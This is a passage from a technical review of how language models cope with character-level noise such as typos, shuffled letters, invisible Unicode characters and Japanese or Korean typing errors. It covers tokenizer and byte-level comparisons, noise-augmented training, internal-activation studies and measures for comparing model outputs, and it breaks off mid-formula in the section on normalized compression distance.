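The third test used CANINE, a model that reads individual characters. Tao and colleagues gave CANINE and three subword models (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT) the same training on sentence meaning, then replaced 10% of the characters. CANINE kept 70% of its clean performance, while the subword models kept 49% to 55% (mean 53%). Under word dropout, all four kept 85% to 90%. This is the most direct evidence of the three tests, although CANINE also differs from the other models in design and earlier training. CANINE still lost 30% of its performance, so a large part of the damage has nothing to do with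 splitting words into tokens.

Token-edit distance also can't predict the damage unless the type of edit is known. When a word edit and a character edit changed the same number of tokens, the word edit moved the sentence's vector about three times as far. Tao and colleagues attribute this to meaning, since deleting "doctor" from a sentence removes information, while misspelling it as "doctro" leaves enough for the model to recover some of it.

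### What happens when only the tokenizer changes?

Most comparisons between tokenizers are hard to interpret because the models also differ in size, design and training text. *TokSuite* avoided most of these differences by training 14 models from scratch, each with about a billion parameters, not counting its token vectors. The models had the same design, training settings and mix of text in five languages. Tokens shared by several vocabularies also started with the same vectors.

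They tested the models on simple questions, such as the capital of France, and had native speakers write perturbed versions. The table shows clean accuracy across the whole benchmark and the share of it that each model lost to typos, scanning errors and similar noise:

| Tokenizer | Clean accuracy | Loss, English noise | Loss, noise in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 76% | 10% | 18% |
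| Comma | 84% | 11% | 20% |
| ByT5 (bytes) | 80% | 14% | 18% |
| Llama 3.2 | 87% | 15% | 24% |
| Aya | 84% | 19% | 25% |
| Average of all 14 | 84% | 15% | 21% |

Reading bytes helped little with English noise. ByT5 lost 14%, compared with an average of 15%, though it did better in the other languages.

TokenMonster had the smallest accuracy loss in English, with a vocabulary of only 32,000 tokens built from English text. The researchers suggest that it helps to represent a word consistently. Many tokenizers have separate tokens for "hello", "Hello" and "hello" with a space in front, while TokenMonster limits such variation. But it had the lowest accuracy of the 14 models on unperturbed text.

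The differences in English are small enough that chance may explain some of them. Three copies of the Llama 3.2 version, trained from different random starting weights, lost 9%, 9% and 14% to English noise.

A model can learn to read typos in simple questions without giving up its tokenizer. In *TokSuite*, the loss to English noise with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer fell from 20% at 300 million parameters to 9% at 7 billion, a drop about as large as the difference between the best and worst tokenizers. Gemma 2 9B, a subword model that Google trained on far more text, lost only 1%. *TokSuite* concludes that the tokenizer matters more for robustness than model size. That may hold for its full set of perturbations, which includes unusual formatting and romanized Chinese, but its noise results suggest otherwise.

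For some perturbations, simply cleaning up the text first works better than splitting it differently. When ordinary letters were replaced with decorative Unicode versions, such as circled letters, ByT5's performance fell by 53%, the same as the average model's. The model with the XGLM tokenizer lost only 11%, because that tokenizer converts most decorative letters to ordinary ones before splitting the text. However, the conversion hides from the model which letters were decorative, and it prevents the model from writing such letters.

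### Does removing the tokenizer remove the fragility?

*Byte Latent Transformer*, published by Meta researchers in December 2024, describes a byte-level model with 8 billion parameters. A small model estimates how hard each next byte is to predict, and a new group of bytes, called a patch, starts where the prediction is hard. A small encoder turns each patch into a vector, the large main model processes the vectors, and a small decoder turns its output back into bytes. The main model runs once per patch instead of once per byte, so it needs far fewer steps.

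The researchers compared it with a subword model trained on the same data, using HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most plausible ending for a passage:

| Noise | Subword model | Byte-level model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 80.6% |
| 10% of characters deleted | 53.8% | 58.2% |
| Random capitals | 55.3% | 65.7% |
| Some characters repeated | 57.0% | 66.6% |
| Capitals with a space after each letter | 45.6% | 57.9% |
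| All capitals | 72.9% | 77.3% |

Averaged over the five kinds of noise, the byte-level model scored about 8 points higher than the subword model. A byte-level model reads every letter that remains but still has to infer missing ones, so its advantage was smaller when characters were deleted than when they were repeated. With repeated characters, it lost 14.0 points and the subword model lost 22.1. With deleted characters, it lost 22.4 points and the subword model lost 25.3, so reading bytes prevented only about a ninth of the loss.

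More training data helped about as much as reading bytes. Llama 3.1, a subword model trained on 16 times as much data, averaged 64.3% on the noisy versions. The byte-level model's five scores average 65.1%. (The paper prints 64.3% for both.)

Later results for byte-level models are mixed. *TokSuite* tested a smaller Byte Latent Transformer, with a billion parameters, which lost 6% to English noise and 23% to noise in other languages, compared with 8% and 18% for Llama 3.2 1B. Bolmo, a family of subword models converted to read bytes, lost 23% to English noise at a billion parameters and 11% at 7 billion. These models had different training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reading bytes. *TokSuite* suggests that a model that learns where to divide bytes may have some of the same weaknesses as a tokenizer. For example, an unexpected letter can make the following bytes harder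 to predict, which may move the patch boundaries.

A model can also divide text by a fixed rule. In *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers*, Neitemeier, Deiseroth and colleagues (2025) split text only at spaces and similar characters. A small encoder reads the characters of each word and produces one vector for the main model, so "doctor" and "doctro" each remain a single unit. They report that models of up to 7 billion parameters matched subword models on standard tasks and were much more robust to perturbed input. A missing or extra space still changes the units, and the rule is poorly suited to languages such as Chinese that don't put spaces between words.

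### What does removing the tokenizer cost?

The simplest byte-level models need more computation to read the same text because they process every byte separately. A Llama 3 token averages 4.4 bytes, so these models take more than four times as many steps. In *TokSuite*, each model trained on about 100 billion tokens, which came to about 100 gigabytes of text for ByT5 and 471 gigabytes for the model with the Gemma 2 tokenizer. Training on less text may partly explain ByT5's lower accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

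Grouping bytes removes most of this extra computation. The patches in the main Byte Latent Transformer average about 4.5 bytes, so its main model takes about as many steps as Llama 3. A version with patches of about 6 bytes, divided at spaces, needed fewer steps but averaged 58.0% on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 60.0% for the subword model. Neitemeier and colleagues' main models take fewer steps than a subword model because their training text has about 0.69 words per token. They can therefore use a larger main model for the same computation, but its parameters take more memory.

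Developers also have to train a new model or convert an existing one. When the Meta researchers used Llama 3.1 as the starting point for a byte-level model, accuracy on MMLU fell only from 66.3% to 63.7%, but accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell from 83.4% to 66.6%.

In *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*, Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026) reduced this loss with distillation, which trains one model to imitate another. They first trained an encoder to turn each token's bytes into the original model's vector for that token. Next, they trained the new model to match the original's next-token probabilities, and then to predict where the original tokenizer would divide the text. Finally, they replaced the token output with a byte output and trained the whole model further.

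The conversion used about 125 billion bytes of text, while the main Byte Latent Transformer was trained on 4.5 trillion. On average across eight benchmarks, the converted Llama 3.2 3B scored 2.9 points below the original, and the converted Qwen3 4B scored 2.2 points below. A converted model receives the letters in a misspelled word, but it learned where to place boundaries from a subword tokenizer, so it may still divide typos in unhelpful places.

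### Training on damaged text

A less demanding option is to keep the tokenizer and include typos in the training data, which Tao and colleagues call noise-augmented training. They continued training several language models on text with character noise, which lowered the average divergence at 10% character noise from 0.30 to 0.17. Training on text with missing words lowered it by the same amount.

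They also trained two Qwen2.5 models to sort news articles into four topics and to label film reviews as positive or negative. One version of each model trained on clean examples, while the other also saw examples with character noise. The table gives accuracy with clean training, followed by accuracy with noise-augmented training:

| Model and task | Clean test | 10% of characters wrong | 30% of characters wrong |
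|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, news | 67% → 68% | 67% → 69% | 46% → 59% |
| 1.5B, reviews | 90% → 87% | 79% → 77% | 57% → 62% |
| 7B, news | 76% → 72% | 76% → 73% | 61% → 66% |
| 7B, reviews | 91% → 91% | 83% → 88% | 55% → 74% |

The training helped in all four cases when 30% of the characters were wrong. At 10%, it helped in two cases and hurt in the other two. Accuracy on clean input fell by 3 points in one case and 4 in another, though Tao and colleagues describe it as essentially unchanged. For a model whose users make only occasional typos, this kind of training could do more harm than good.

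The benefit may also be limited to the kind of noise used in training, as Belinkov and Bisk found for translation systems. In a similar experiment, training embedding models on character noise helped only with character noise. Models trained on a mixture of character, keyboard and word noise declined just as slowly under character noise and stayed robust to missing words. Noise-augmented training also increased the spread in the language models' responses to character noise from 4.9% to about 12%, so a developer can't rely on another model's results to predict how much the training will help.

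## How much corruption can current models withstand, and how do they recover the meaning?

Some current language models can solve most maths problems even when every long word is scrambled, but a few typos can lower a model's exam score by several points. Researchers have cited results like these as evidence of both robustness and fragility.

The best evidence that models are robust comes from Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*. They shuffled the letters of nearly every word in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, so that "A robe takes 2 bolts" became "A bero tskea 2 tsolb". DeepSeek-Reasoner solved 90.4% of the scrambled problems, compared with 94.4% of the clean ones.

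The best evidence that models are fragile comes from Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*. They put one mild typo in 5% of the words of MMLU questions, which is about one word in 20:

| Model | Clean | Typos in 5% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.1% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5 nano | 91.3% | 86.5% |

The idea that models can read scrambled text dates to 2023, when *Unnatural Error Correction*, by Cao, Kojima and colleagues, reported that GPT-4 could restore sentences in which every word was scrambled. Its corrections removed 95% of the edit distance between the scrambled and original sentences. GPT-4 is now obsolete, and the prompt asked it to repair the text, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

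### How much damage does each test do?

Zhuo and colleagues' typo method is much harsher than its name suggests. It makes four edits to each chosen word, in this order:

| Edit | "planet" | "bus" |
|---|---|---|
| Delete an inner letter | plnet | bs |
| Substitute a similar or neighbouring character | plmet | bd |
| Swap two neighbours | plmte | db |
| Insert a random letter | plmhte | dxb |

Two of the six letters in "planet" are gone, and "bus" has only its "b" left. Shuffling would keep every letter of both words.

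This difference shows in the scores of Qwen3-30B, an open model that can either write a long chain of reasoning before it answers ("thinking") or answer without one. Without thinking, it scored:

| Share of words altered | Four typos per word | Letters shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| 30% | 48.2% | 71.6% |
| 50% | 29.5% | 60.5% |
| 70% | 12.2% | 51.3% |
| All | 1.1% | 40.7% |

"All" means every word of three or more letters. Numbers stay intact, so in a maths test a model that recognizes "bolts", "half" and "total" may be able to work out the rest.

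When Zhuo and colleagues applied only one of the four edits to each word, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell by at most about 40 points, even with every word altered. Deletion did the most harm and insertion the least, as one would expect if lost letters are the main problem.

Part of the disagreement about robustness therefore comes from the perturbation rate. Altering 30% of the words with four edits each averages 1.2 edits per eligible word, which is 24 times Suresh and colleagues' lowest rate of 0.05. Suresh and colleagues also use milder edits. They swap two neighbouring letters, replace a letter with one from a nearby key, or change capitals, but they don't delete letters or alter numbers.

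But the MMLU result is harder to explain because so few mild typos did so much harm. GPT-4o mini lost 7.3 points when 5% of the words had typos, and only another 6.1 when the rate rose to 75%. If every typo did similar harm, the second loss would be far larger. Moradi and Samwald similarly found that the first edit caused most of the damage in older classifiers.

Memorization may explain part of the early fall. MMLU questions are widely available online, and one wrong letter is enough to break an exact match with a memorized question. Suresh and colleagues repeated the test on MMLU-CF, a version designed to avoid questions that appear in training data. Llama 3.1 8B lost 7.4 points with typos in 75% of the words, less than half its loss on MMLU with typos in 5%. They reasonably conclude that memorization can't be the only cause, since accuracy still fell. But the smaller fall suggests that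 memorization, or some other difference between the clean and perturbed runs, inflated the original loss. In Liu and colleagues' typo test, LLaMA-3-8B fell to about 50% only at the highest typo rate.

### Which models withstand the most?

Zhuo and colleagues ran the same maths problems on 14 combinations of model and mode. They also tested a third kind of damage, in which they inserted an invisible Unicode character after every visible one. A person sees no change, but the tokenizer has to cut each word into single letters with unfamiliar tokens between them. The table gives accuracy for nine of the 14:

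| Model | Clean | Typos, 30% of words | Typos, all words | Shuffled, all words | Invisible characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 74.8% | 16.0% | 90.4% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3% | 69.0% | 11.9% | 82.6% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 96.4% | 68.4% | 6.6% | 58.0% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8% | 50.3% | 3.3% | 71.6% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 95.6% | 61.6% | 2.7% | 38.4% | 57.5% |
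| Qwen3-30B | 94.1% | 48.2% | 1.1% | 40.7% | 43.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 62.5% | 6.9% | 35.8% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 94.7% | 54.0% | 0.8% | 26.7% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.0% | 17.2% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

(The paper's text gives 57.5% as the score of Qwen3-30B with three invisible characters per visible one. According to its table, that is the thinking-mode score with one, and the score with three is 2.2%.)

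Six of these models scored between 93% and 96% on clean problems, with or without thinking, but their scores on fully shuffled ones ranged from 26.7% to 90.4%. A model's score on clean problems is therefore a poor predictor of how well it handles heavy damage.

Zhuo and colleagues conclude that larger Qwen3 models are consistently more robust and that Llama models do worse than the others. Their tables fully support the claim about size only when every word is shuffled, where accuracy rises with each step up in size. Qwen3-14B beat Qwen3-30B when 30% to 70% of the words were shuffled, and it beat Qwen3-235B when 30% of the words had typos. One possible reason is that the two larger models use part of their parameters for each token (3 billion of 30 billion and 22 billion of 235 billion). The claim about Llama is true for invisible characters, but when 30% of the words had typos, Llama 3.1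 70B did better than both Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-235B without thinking mode.

Thinking helped with moderate damage, adding 13 points for Qwen3-30B and 18 for Qwen3-235B at the 30% typo rate. But when every word was shuffled, Qwen3-235B scored 13.6 points lower with thinking than without. DeepSeek's reasoning version did better than its chat version on the same problems, so reasoning does not reliably help or hurt at this level of damage.

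Invisible characters did less harm when they followed a regular pattern. Qwen3-30B scored 67.1% when Zhuo and colleagues inserted the same invisible character every time, but about 2% when they chose each one at random from all 256 Unicode characters of that kind. They don't say how many they inserted for this comparison, but the second score matches their results for three per visible character. A model can apparently learn within one prompt to ignore a repeated symbol, but not one that keeps changing.

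These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may withstand more corruption. However, no model can restore lost letters when the surrounding text doesn't determine what they were.

### How does the task matter?

Adding irrelevant text before a corrupted problem can raise or lower a model's score. Zhuo and colleagues put an irrelevant story about an arcade game before each maths problem. With typos in 30% of the words, the story raised Qwen3-30B's score from 48.2% to between 58% and 61%. With one invisible character after every visible one, the score fell from 43.4% to 37.0% with the shortest story and 5.2% with the longest. They also write that long prefixes did no harm to shuffled text, but their table gives scores of about 1% for fully shuffled problems with a story and 40.7% without one, so either the text or the table must be wrong.

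A Japanese study gives a clearer comparison between tasks. Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, tested 11 models with 0.5 billion to 20 billion parameters. They took 128 multiple-choice questions from each of three benchmarks and altered about 10% of the eligible characters or words in each question, with a minimum of one. When they replaced letters, average accuracy fell by 11.7 points on everyday common-sense questions, from 84.7% to 73.0%, but by only 4.2 points on exam questions, from 56.3% to 52.1%. (The paper prints 49.4% for the last figure, but its scores for the individual models average 52.1%.)

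The models started with more correct answers on the common-sense questions, but they also lost a larger share of those answers, 14% compared with 7%. These questions are short, so a single typo is more likely to affect the word that determines the answer.

### Korean and Japanese typing errors

One wrong key can replace a whole word in Japanese, while in English it usually produces one wrong letter. This is because people type Japanese sounds in Latin letters, and software called an input method editor converts them into Japanese characters. For example, typing "sanka" gives 参加 ("participation"), but swapping the last two letters gives "sanak", which the software may turn into 三亜k, a meaningless string.

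Mibayashi and Ohshima simulated this process by converting words to Latin letters, making an error, and converting them back. Average accuracy over the three benchmarks was:

| Error | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.9% |
| Two letters swapped before conversion | 56.2% |
| One letter replaced before conversion | 54.2% |
| Wrong word with the same pronunciation | 60.5% |
| Latin-letter word partly converted to Japanese script | 60.9% |
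| Wide versions of Latin letters and digits | 61.0% |

The last three errors may seem harmless only because many questions contained little for them to change. The same-pronunciation errors came from a fixed list of words, and the last two can only affect Latin letters or digits. On the common-sense questions, several models scored exactly the same with and without these errors. The test also had only 384 questions, so a difference of a point or two for a single model could be due to chance.

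Korean combines two or more letters, called jamo, into each written syllable. For example, 감 consists of ㄱ, ㅏ and ㅁ. If a typist misses the last key, the result is 가, which is also a valid syllable, so nothing marks it as an error. If the typist presses the keys in the wrong order, the syllable can split into separate letters.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, tested such errors on KMMLU, a set of 35,030 questions from Korean exams. They applied five kinds of error at five rates, from 5% to 25% of the syllables in the question, and left the answer options intact. That gave 875,750 damaged questions. The table shows accuracy for three of the errors, averaged over the five rates:

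| Model | Clean | Letters reordered in a syllable | Final consonant missing | Spaces missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 2.4B | 41.9% | 38.4% | 38.9% | 41.7% |
| EXAONE 7.8B | 47.2% | 41.4% | 43.3% | 46.9% |
| A.X-3.1-Light | 49.5% | 46.2% | 45.6% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 46.4% | 46.3% | 50.4% |

The losses look small because guessing earns 25% on four-option questions. At the highest corruption rate, EXAONE 7.8B lost up to 10.0 points, almost half of its 22-point lead over guessing. It also lost more to reordered letters than the 2.4-billion-parameter version, so its larger size didn't make it more robust. Korean-focused training didn't clearly help either, since Qwen3-4B, a general multilingual model, lost about as much as the Korean models.

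Missing spaces did almost no harm. Lee and Lee suggest that the tokenizers partly recover the word boundaries. But the same error rate also makes fewer edits here, because it applies to spaces rather than syllables, and Korean text has fewer spaces.

### Is broken tokenization enough to cause the losses?

To separate the effect of split words from that of lost or wrong letters, Zhuo and colleagues gave the models clean problems but made every character its own token. In a second version, they cut each word at a random place and tokenized the two halves separately.

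| Model | Normal tokens | Single characters | Random cut in each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1% | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 88.3% | 93.2% |

The paper doesn't say whether Qwen3-30B used thinking, but its score on unaltered text matches its score without thinking. Splitting every word into characters lowered the model's score by 2.7 points, while typos in 30% of the words lowered it by 45.9. So for a large model, unusual token boundaries alone can't explain most of the damage from this typo method. The model must have learned in training how single letters combine into words.

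Splitting matters much more for small models. In the same test, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 82.8% to 69.6% and Qwen3-0.6B from 58.9% to 24.0%. Results from small models can therefore exaggerate how much tokenization contributes to the failures of large ones.

This test also doesn't show how splitting and noise combine, because the letters stay in order, with exactly one in each token. With real typos, wrong letters can merge with right ones into a single token. Such merging can make even regular, removable noise very hard for a model to read. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted a visible "A" after every character, Qwen3-30B's score fell to 3.2%, lower than when they inserted two. The tokenizer often merged a single "A" with the letter beside it. When they forced it to keep every character separate, one "A" was no longer worse than two.

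### Do models rewrite damaged text or repair it silently?

Zhuo and colleagues tested whether models handle a scrambled problem by first writing out a clean copy, as a person might. They gave Qwen3-30B problems with one invisible character after each visible one, then had it classify its own answers. They used the model's non-thinking mode, in which it still writes out its working.

| What the answer contains | Share of answers | Correct |
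|---|---|---|
| An accurate clean copy of the problem | 22.4% | 93% |
| A copy with errors or omissions | 44.9% | 28% |
| No copy | 32.7% | 33% |

About two-thirds of the answers include a rewritten problem. Zhuo and colleagues combine the first two rows and report that these answers are correct more often than those without a rewrite (49.6% compared with 33%). The separate rows show that this advantage comes entirely from accurate copies, since answers with a faulty copy were correct slightly less often than answers with no copy. An accurate copy may also be a result of the model understanding the problem rather than the cause.

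Changing the prompt gives better evidence that writing out a copy of the problem helps. When Zhuo and colleagues told Qwen3-30B that the text contained invisible characters and asked it to remove them first, almost every answer included a copy, and accuracy rose from 43.4% to 66.0%. One worked example raised it to 78.8%. (The paper's text gives different figures and attributes them to thinking mode, but its table lists 43.4% as the score without thinking.) Llama 3.1 70B rarely rewrote the problem unprompted, and the worked example raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 50.8%. The prompts also told or showed the models what was wrong with the text, so writing a copy may not account for the whole gain.

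The effect was smaller for damage that a person can see. Qwen3-30B wrote a copy in 97% of its answers when 30% of the words had typos, and in nearly all of them when words were shuffled. Zhuo and colleagues then required or forbade rewriting:

| Damage | No instruction | Must rewrite | Must not rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, 30% of words | 48.2% | 48.7% | 47.6% |
| Typos, 50% of words | 29.5% | 25.3% | 28.1% |
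| Shuffled, 30% of words | 71.6% | 76.0% | 68.8% |
| Shuffled, 70% of words | 51.3% | 51.8% | 43.1% |
| Shuffled, all words | 40.7% | 34.5% | 35.0% |

Forbidding the model from writing out a corrected copy of the text lowered scores by 3 to 8 points when 30% to 70% of the words were shuffled, and by less than 2 points with typos. If the model followed the instruction, it did most of its recovery without writing anything out. When the text was too badly damaged, requiring a copy didn't help, probably because the model then worked from its own incorrect version.

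The copies also suggest silent repair. The model produced "the" as one token, even when Zhuo and colleagues split the copy in the worked example into single characters. If it had worked letter by letter, it would have turned "t", noise, "h", noise, "e" into three separate letter tokens, so it must have identified the word before writing the first letter. An explicit copy may then help the model understand the whole problem, which is how Zhuo and colleagues interpret their results.

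Models can detect typos and still lose accuracy because of them. Suresh and colleagues found that GPT-5 nano mentioned the typos in most of its reasoning, yet its accuracy fell by 4.8 points. In Korean, Lee and Lee warned models that the question might contain typos but allowed only a one-letter answer. The warning changed little, and it made Qwen3-4B worse on every kind of error. Running a Korean grammar corrector first didn't reliably help either. It repaired some loose letters but missed errors that formed valid syllables, and in one badly damaged question it deleted the word "accounting".

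Asking the models to reason step by step improved accuracy in Korean, but much of the gain was unrelated to typos. On questions with reordered letters, accuracy rose by 3.4 points for EXAONE 7.8B and 1.1 for Qwen3-4B. On clean questions, it rose by 2.5 and 3.2 points. Reasoning therefore made Qwen3-4B more accurate on both kinds of question but widened the gap between them.

### What happens inside the model?

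If a model repairs words without writing out the corrections, its internal activations (the lists of numbers computed for each token at each layer) should show some trace of the repair. Zhuo and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B on text in which three invisible characters followed each visible one. They found that some attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens to take information from, drew mostly on the visible characters. But the model solved only 0.3% of the problems in that condition, so picking out the visible characters is not enough to understand the text.

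For shuffled words, they suggest that the model's position encoding keeps neighbouring letters close together, so the model can treat them as a set. They didn't test this explanation.

Lee and Lee found that activations carry information about typos that is separate from whether the answer is right. They trained a linear classifier on activations from clean and damaged versions of 176 Korean questions, then tested it on other questions with a type of jamo error absent from training. Its average AUC was between 0.905 and 0.943 for the four models. Activations for damaged questions also shifted in a similar direction whether or not the model answered correctly.

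They used the classifier to request step-by-step reasoning only when it detected a probable typo. This kept most of the gain on jamo errors and cut average output length by about 37%. On questions that all four models answered correctly when clean, selecting questions with the classifier beat selecting the same number at random by up to 2.3 points at the highest error rate. The signal is therefore useful for detecting damage, but this doesn't show that the model uses the same information to repair words.

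#### Counting internal features

Suresh and colleagues studied typos with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each activation as a combination of a few recurring patterns, called features. If x is the activation for one token, the autoencoder computes

z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz

Here W, b and D are learned values, z lists the strength of each feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so many features are off. Training minimizes

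‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes the total strength of the features. Text unlike the training data should activate more features, leave a larger reconstruction error, or both. Suresh and colleagues combine the two in an "energy score":

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖²/s + Σᵢ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

In this formula, s is the median reconstruction error on the training text and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which feature i is active. Rare features therefore raise the score more than common ones.

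The researchers first trained a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on simple children's stories with almost no typos. The model read one character at a time, and the typos they added didn't change the length of any word, so neither new token boundaries nor longer inputs could affect the result. Putting a typo in every word activated nearly 30% more distinct features in the sixth of the model's eight layers. With typos in half of the words, the average energy score rose from 527.9 to 568.7.

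In Llama 3.1 8B, typos in 75% of the words of MMLU-CF questions raised the number of active features by up to 10.2%. This result is harder to interpret because typos usually increase the number of tokens, which can activate more distinct features. Suresh and colleagues call the extra features "spurious", but some of them may represent the misspelling itself or possible corrections. Accuracy fell as the number of features rose, but this doesn't show that the features caused the errors.

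Training Llama to bring its feature activations for faulty speech transcripts closer to those for the clean text improved its answers to questions about the transcripts. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 49.5% to 58.3%. But it rose almost as much on clean text, from 60.0% to 67.9%, so most of the benefit was a general improvement at the task. The gap between clean and faulty text narrowed only from 10.5 to 9.6 points.

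#### Following the damage through the layers

In the same study that compared random and adversarial edits, Chan and colleagues traced the effects of six kinds of random damage through four GPT-2 models and two small Qwen2.5 models. In GPT-2, replacing 5% of the characters changed the generated text about three times as much as replacing 5% of the tokens, though these aren't equal amounts of damage. Character noise also made the internal activations least similar to those for the clean text. Comparing activations is unreliable for typos, however, because a typo changes the number of tokens, so the tenth token in the clean text and the tenth in the perturbed text may belong to different words.

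In an earlier analysis, *Input Perturbations Propagate Differently*, Emily Liu, one of the same researchers, replaced or shuffled whole tokens in GPT-2's input, which keeps the positions aligned. The activations stayed close to those for the clean input in the early layers but moved further away in the middle and later ones. Silent repair should bring the two closer together again, but GPT-2 showed no overall sign of that.

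To find out which parts of GPT-2 carry the damage, Chan and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the model on perturbed text, replaced the output of one attention head with its output from the clean run, and measured how much of the lost performance came back:

recovery = 100 × (patched − perturbed) / (clean − perturbed)

Attention heads that tend to copy the tokens they attend to gave the most recovery. The rank correlation between a head's copying score and its recovery, measured by negative log-likelihood, was 0.74 for replaced tokens and 0.60 for shuffled ones. After averaging the results for each head and accounting for its layer and the size of its weights, the correlations were 0.73 and 0.51. This is only an association, and it doesn't cover typos, because patching requires the clean and perturbed text to have the same number of tokens.

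This work also used small models, which limits what it can show about silent repair. Chan and colleagues studied attention heads only in the smallest GPT-2, and the two Qwen2.5 models had at most 1.5 billion parameters. Zhuo and colleagues' smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, solved fewer than 1% of fully shuffled problems, while DeepSeek-Reasoner solved 90.4%. If models acquire this ability only as they become larger or train on more text, GPT-2 may lack the mechanism researchers are looking for.

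## How can two outputs be compared?

In a multiple-choice test, a tester only has to check whether the two answer letters match. Comparing free-text answers requires a measure of distance, because two answers with the same content rarely match character for character. Such measures can compare characters, words, compressed file sizes, meanings, or the probabilities from which the model samples its answer.

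Suppose a model gives these two answers:

- **To the clean prompt:** "The train leaves at 9."
- **To the perturbed prompt:** "The train departs at 9."

### Characters and words

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. Write D(i, j) for the distance between the first i characters of one string and the first j characters of the other. A program starts from D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j, then fills in the rest with

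D(i, j) = min{ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c }

where c is 0 if character i of the first string equals character j of the second, and 1 if not. The three terms stand for a deletion, an insertion, and a substitution or match.

Turning "leaves" into "departs" takes four edits: replacing "l" with "d", inserting "p" after the first "e", replacing "v" with "r", and replacing the second "e" with "t". The rest of the sentence stays the same, so the distance between the two answers is 4. Dividing this by the length of the longer answer, 23 characters, gives 0.17 and allows distances to be compared across answers of different lengths.

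Edit distance depends heavily on order. If a model gives the same two paragraphs in the opposite order, the distance is large, because moving a paragraph counts as deleting it and inserting it again.

Jaccard overlap ignores order. If A and B are the sets of words in the two answers, then

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The two answers share "the", "train", "at" and "9", and they contain six different words between them, so J = 4/6 = 0.67 and the distance is 1 − J = 0.33. A tester can keep some of the word order by comparing pairs of neighbouring words instead. The answers share two of six different pairs, so J falls to 0.33. As with perturbation rates, the result means little unless the tester states whether the unit is words or word pairs.

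### The ideal information distance

A tester who uses edit distance or Jaccard overlap decides in advance what counts as a difference. The normalized compression distance (NCD) is based on a theory meant to avoid this choice.

The theory starts from the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x, which is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops. The string "01" repeated 500,000 times has low complexity because a short program can print it. A random string of the same length has high complexity because the program has to contain nearly all of its characters. The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it receives y as input. Changing the programming language changes these values by at most a constant.

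Vitányi, Balbach and colleagues (2008), in *Normalized Information Distance*, explain how to turn complexity into a distance. An image and its negative differ in every pixel, but they are close in this theory because a very short program ("invert every pixel") turns one into the other. Conditional complexity alone won't do as a distance, because it depends on the direction. A short program can turn the *Mona Lisa* into a blank canvas, while the reverse needs a full description of the painting. The information distance therefore takes the harder direction:

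E(x, y) = max{ K(x|y), K(y|x) }

Apart from a small logarithmic term, this is also the length of the shortest single program that converts x into y and y into x. Adding the lengths for the two directions would count some information twice. For example, if x and y are unrelated random strings of n bits, a list of the positions where they differ takes n bits and can be used to convert either string into the other.

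The distance also has to take account of size. Two strings of a million bits that differ in 1,000 bits are very similar, while two strings of 1,000 bits that differ in 1,000 bits are not. The normalized information distance (NID) is

NID(x, y) = max{ K(x|y), K(y|x) } / max{ K(x), K(y) }

The normalized information distance runs from 0 for identical strings to about 1 for strings with nothing in common. It divides the information distance between two strings by the complexity of the more complex one. Dividing by length instead would break the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. Dividing by the complexity of the pair would give two unrelated strings a distance of only about 1/2.

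A theorem in *The similarity metric*, the paper by Li and colleagues on this distance, explains its appeal. For every normalized distance f in a very wide class,

NID(x, y) ≤ f(x, y) + O(1/K), where K = min{ K(x), K(y) }

If two strings are close by any measure in the class, whether it counts letters, words or rhymes, they are also close by normalized information distance (NID), up to an error term. The error term shrinks as the strings contain more information, so the guarantee is weak for short answers.

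No program can compute NID. To compute K(x), it would have to verify that no shorter program prints x, and no general method can determine whether a given program will ever stop.

### From the ideal distance to NCD

Complexity is the size of a string after the best possible compression, so the obvious substitute is its size after compression by a real program such as gzip. A compressor has no direct counterpart to K(x|y), but a short derivation removes the conditional terms. A program can print x followed by y by first printing x and then using x to print y, so K(xy) is about K(x) + K(y|x). Rearranging gives

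K(y|x) ≈ K(xy) − K(x) and K(x|y) ≈ K(xy) − K(y)

The larger of the two is the one that subtracts the smaller complexity, so E(x, y) ≈ K(xy) − min{ K(x), K(y) }. Cilibrasi and Vitányi (2005), in *Clustering by Compression*, replaced K with C, the compressed size:

NCD(x, y) = [ C(xy) − min{ C(x), C(y) } ] / max{ C(x), C(y) }

Here xy is the first text followed directly by the second. Suppose, with sizes assumed for illustration, that the clean answer compresses to 200 bytes, the perturbed answer to 210 and the two together to 260. Then

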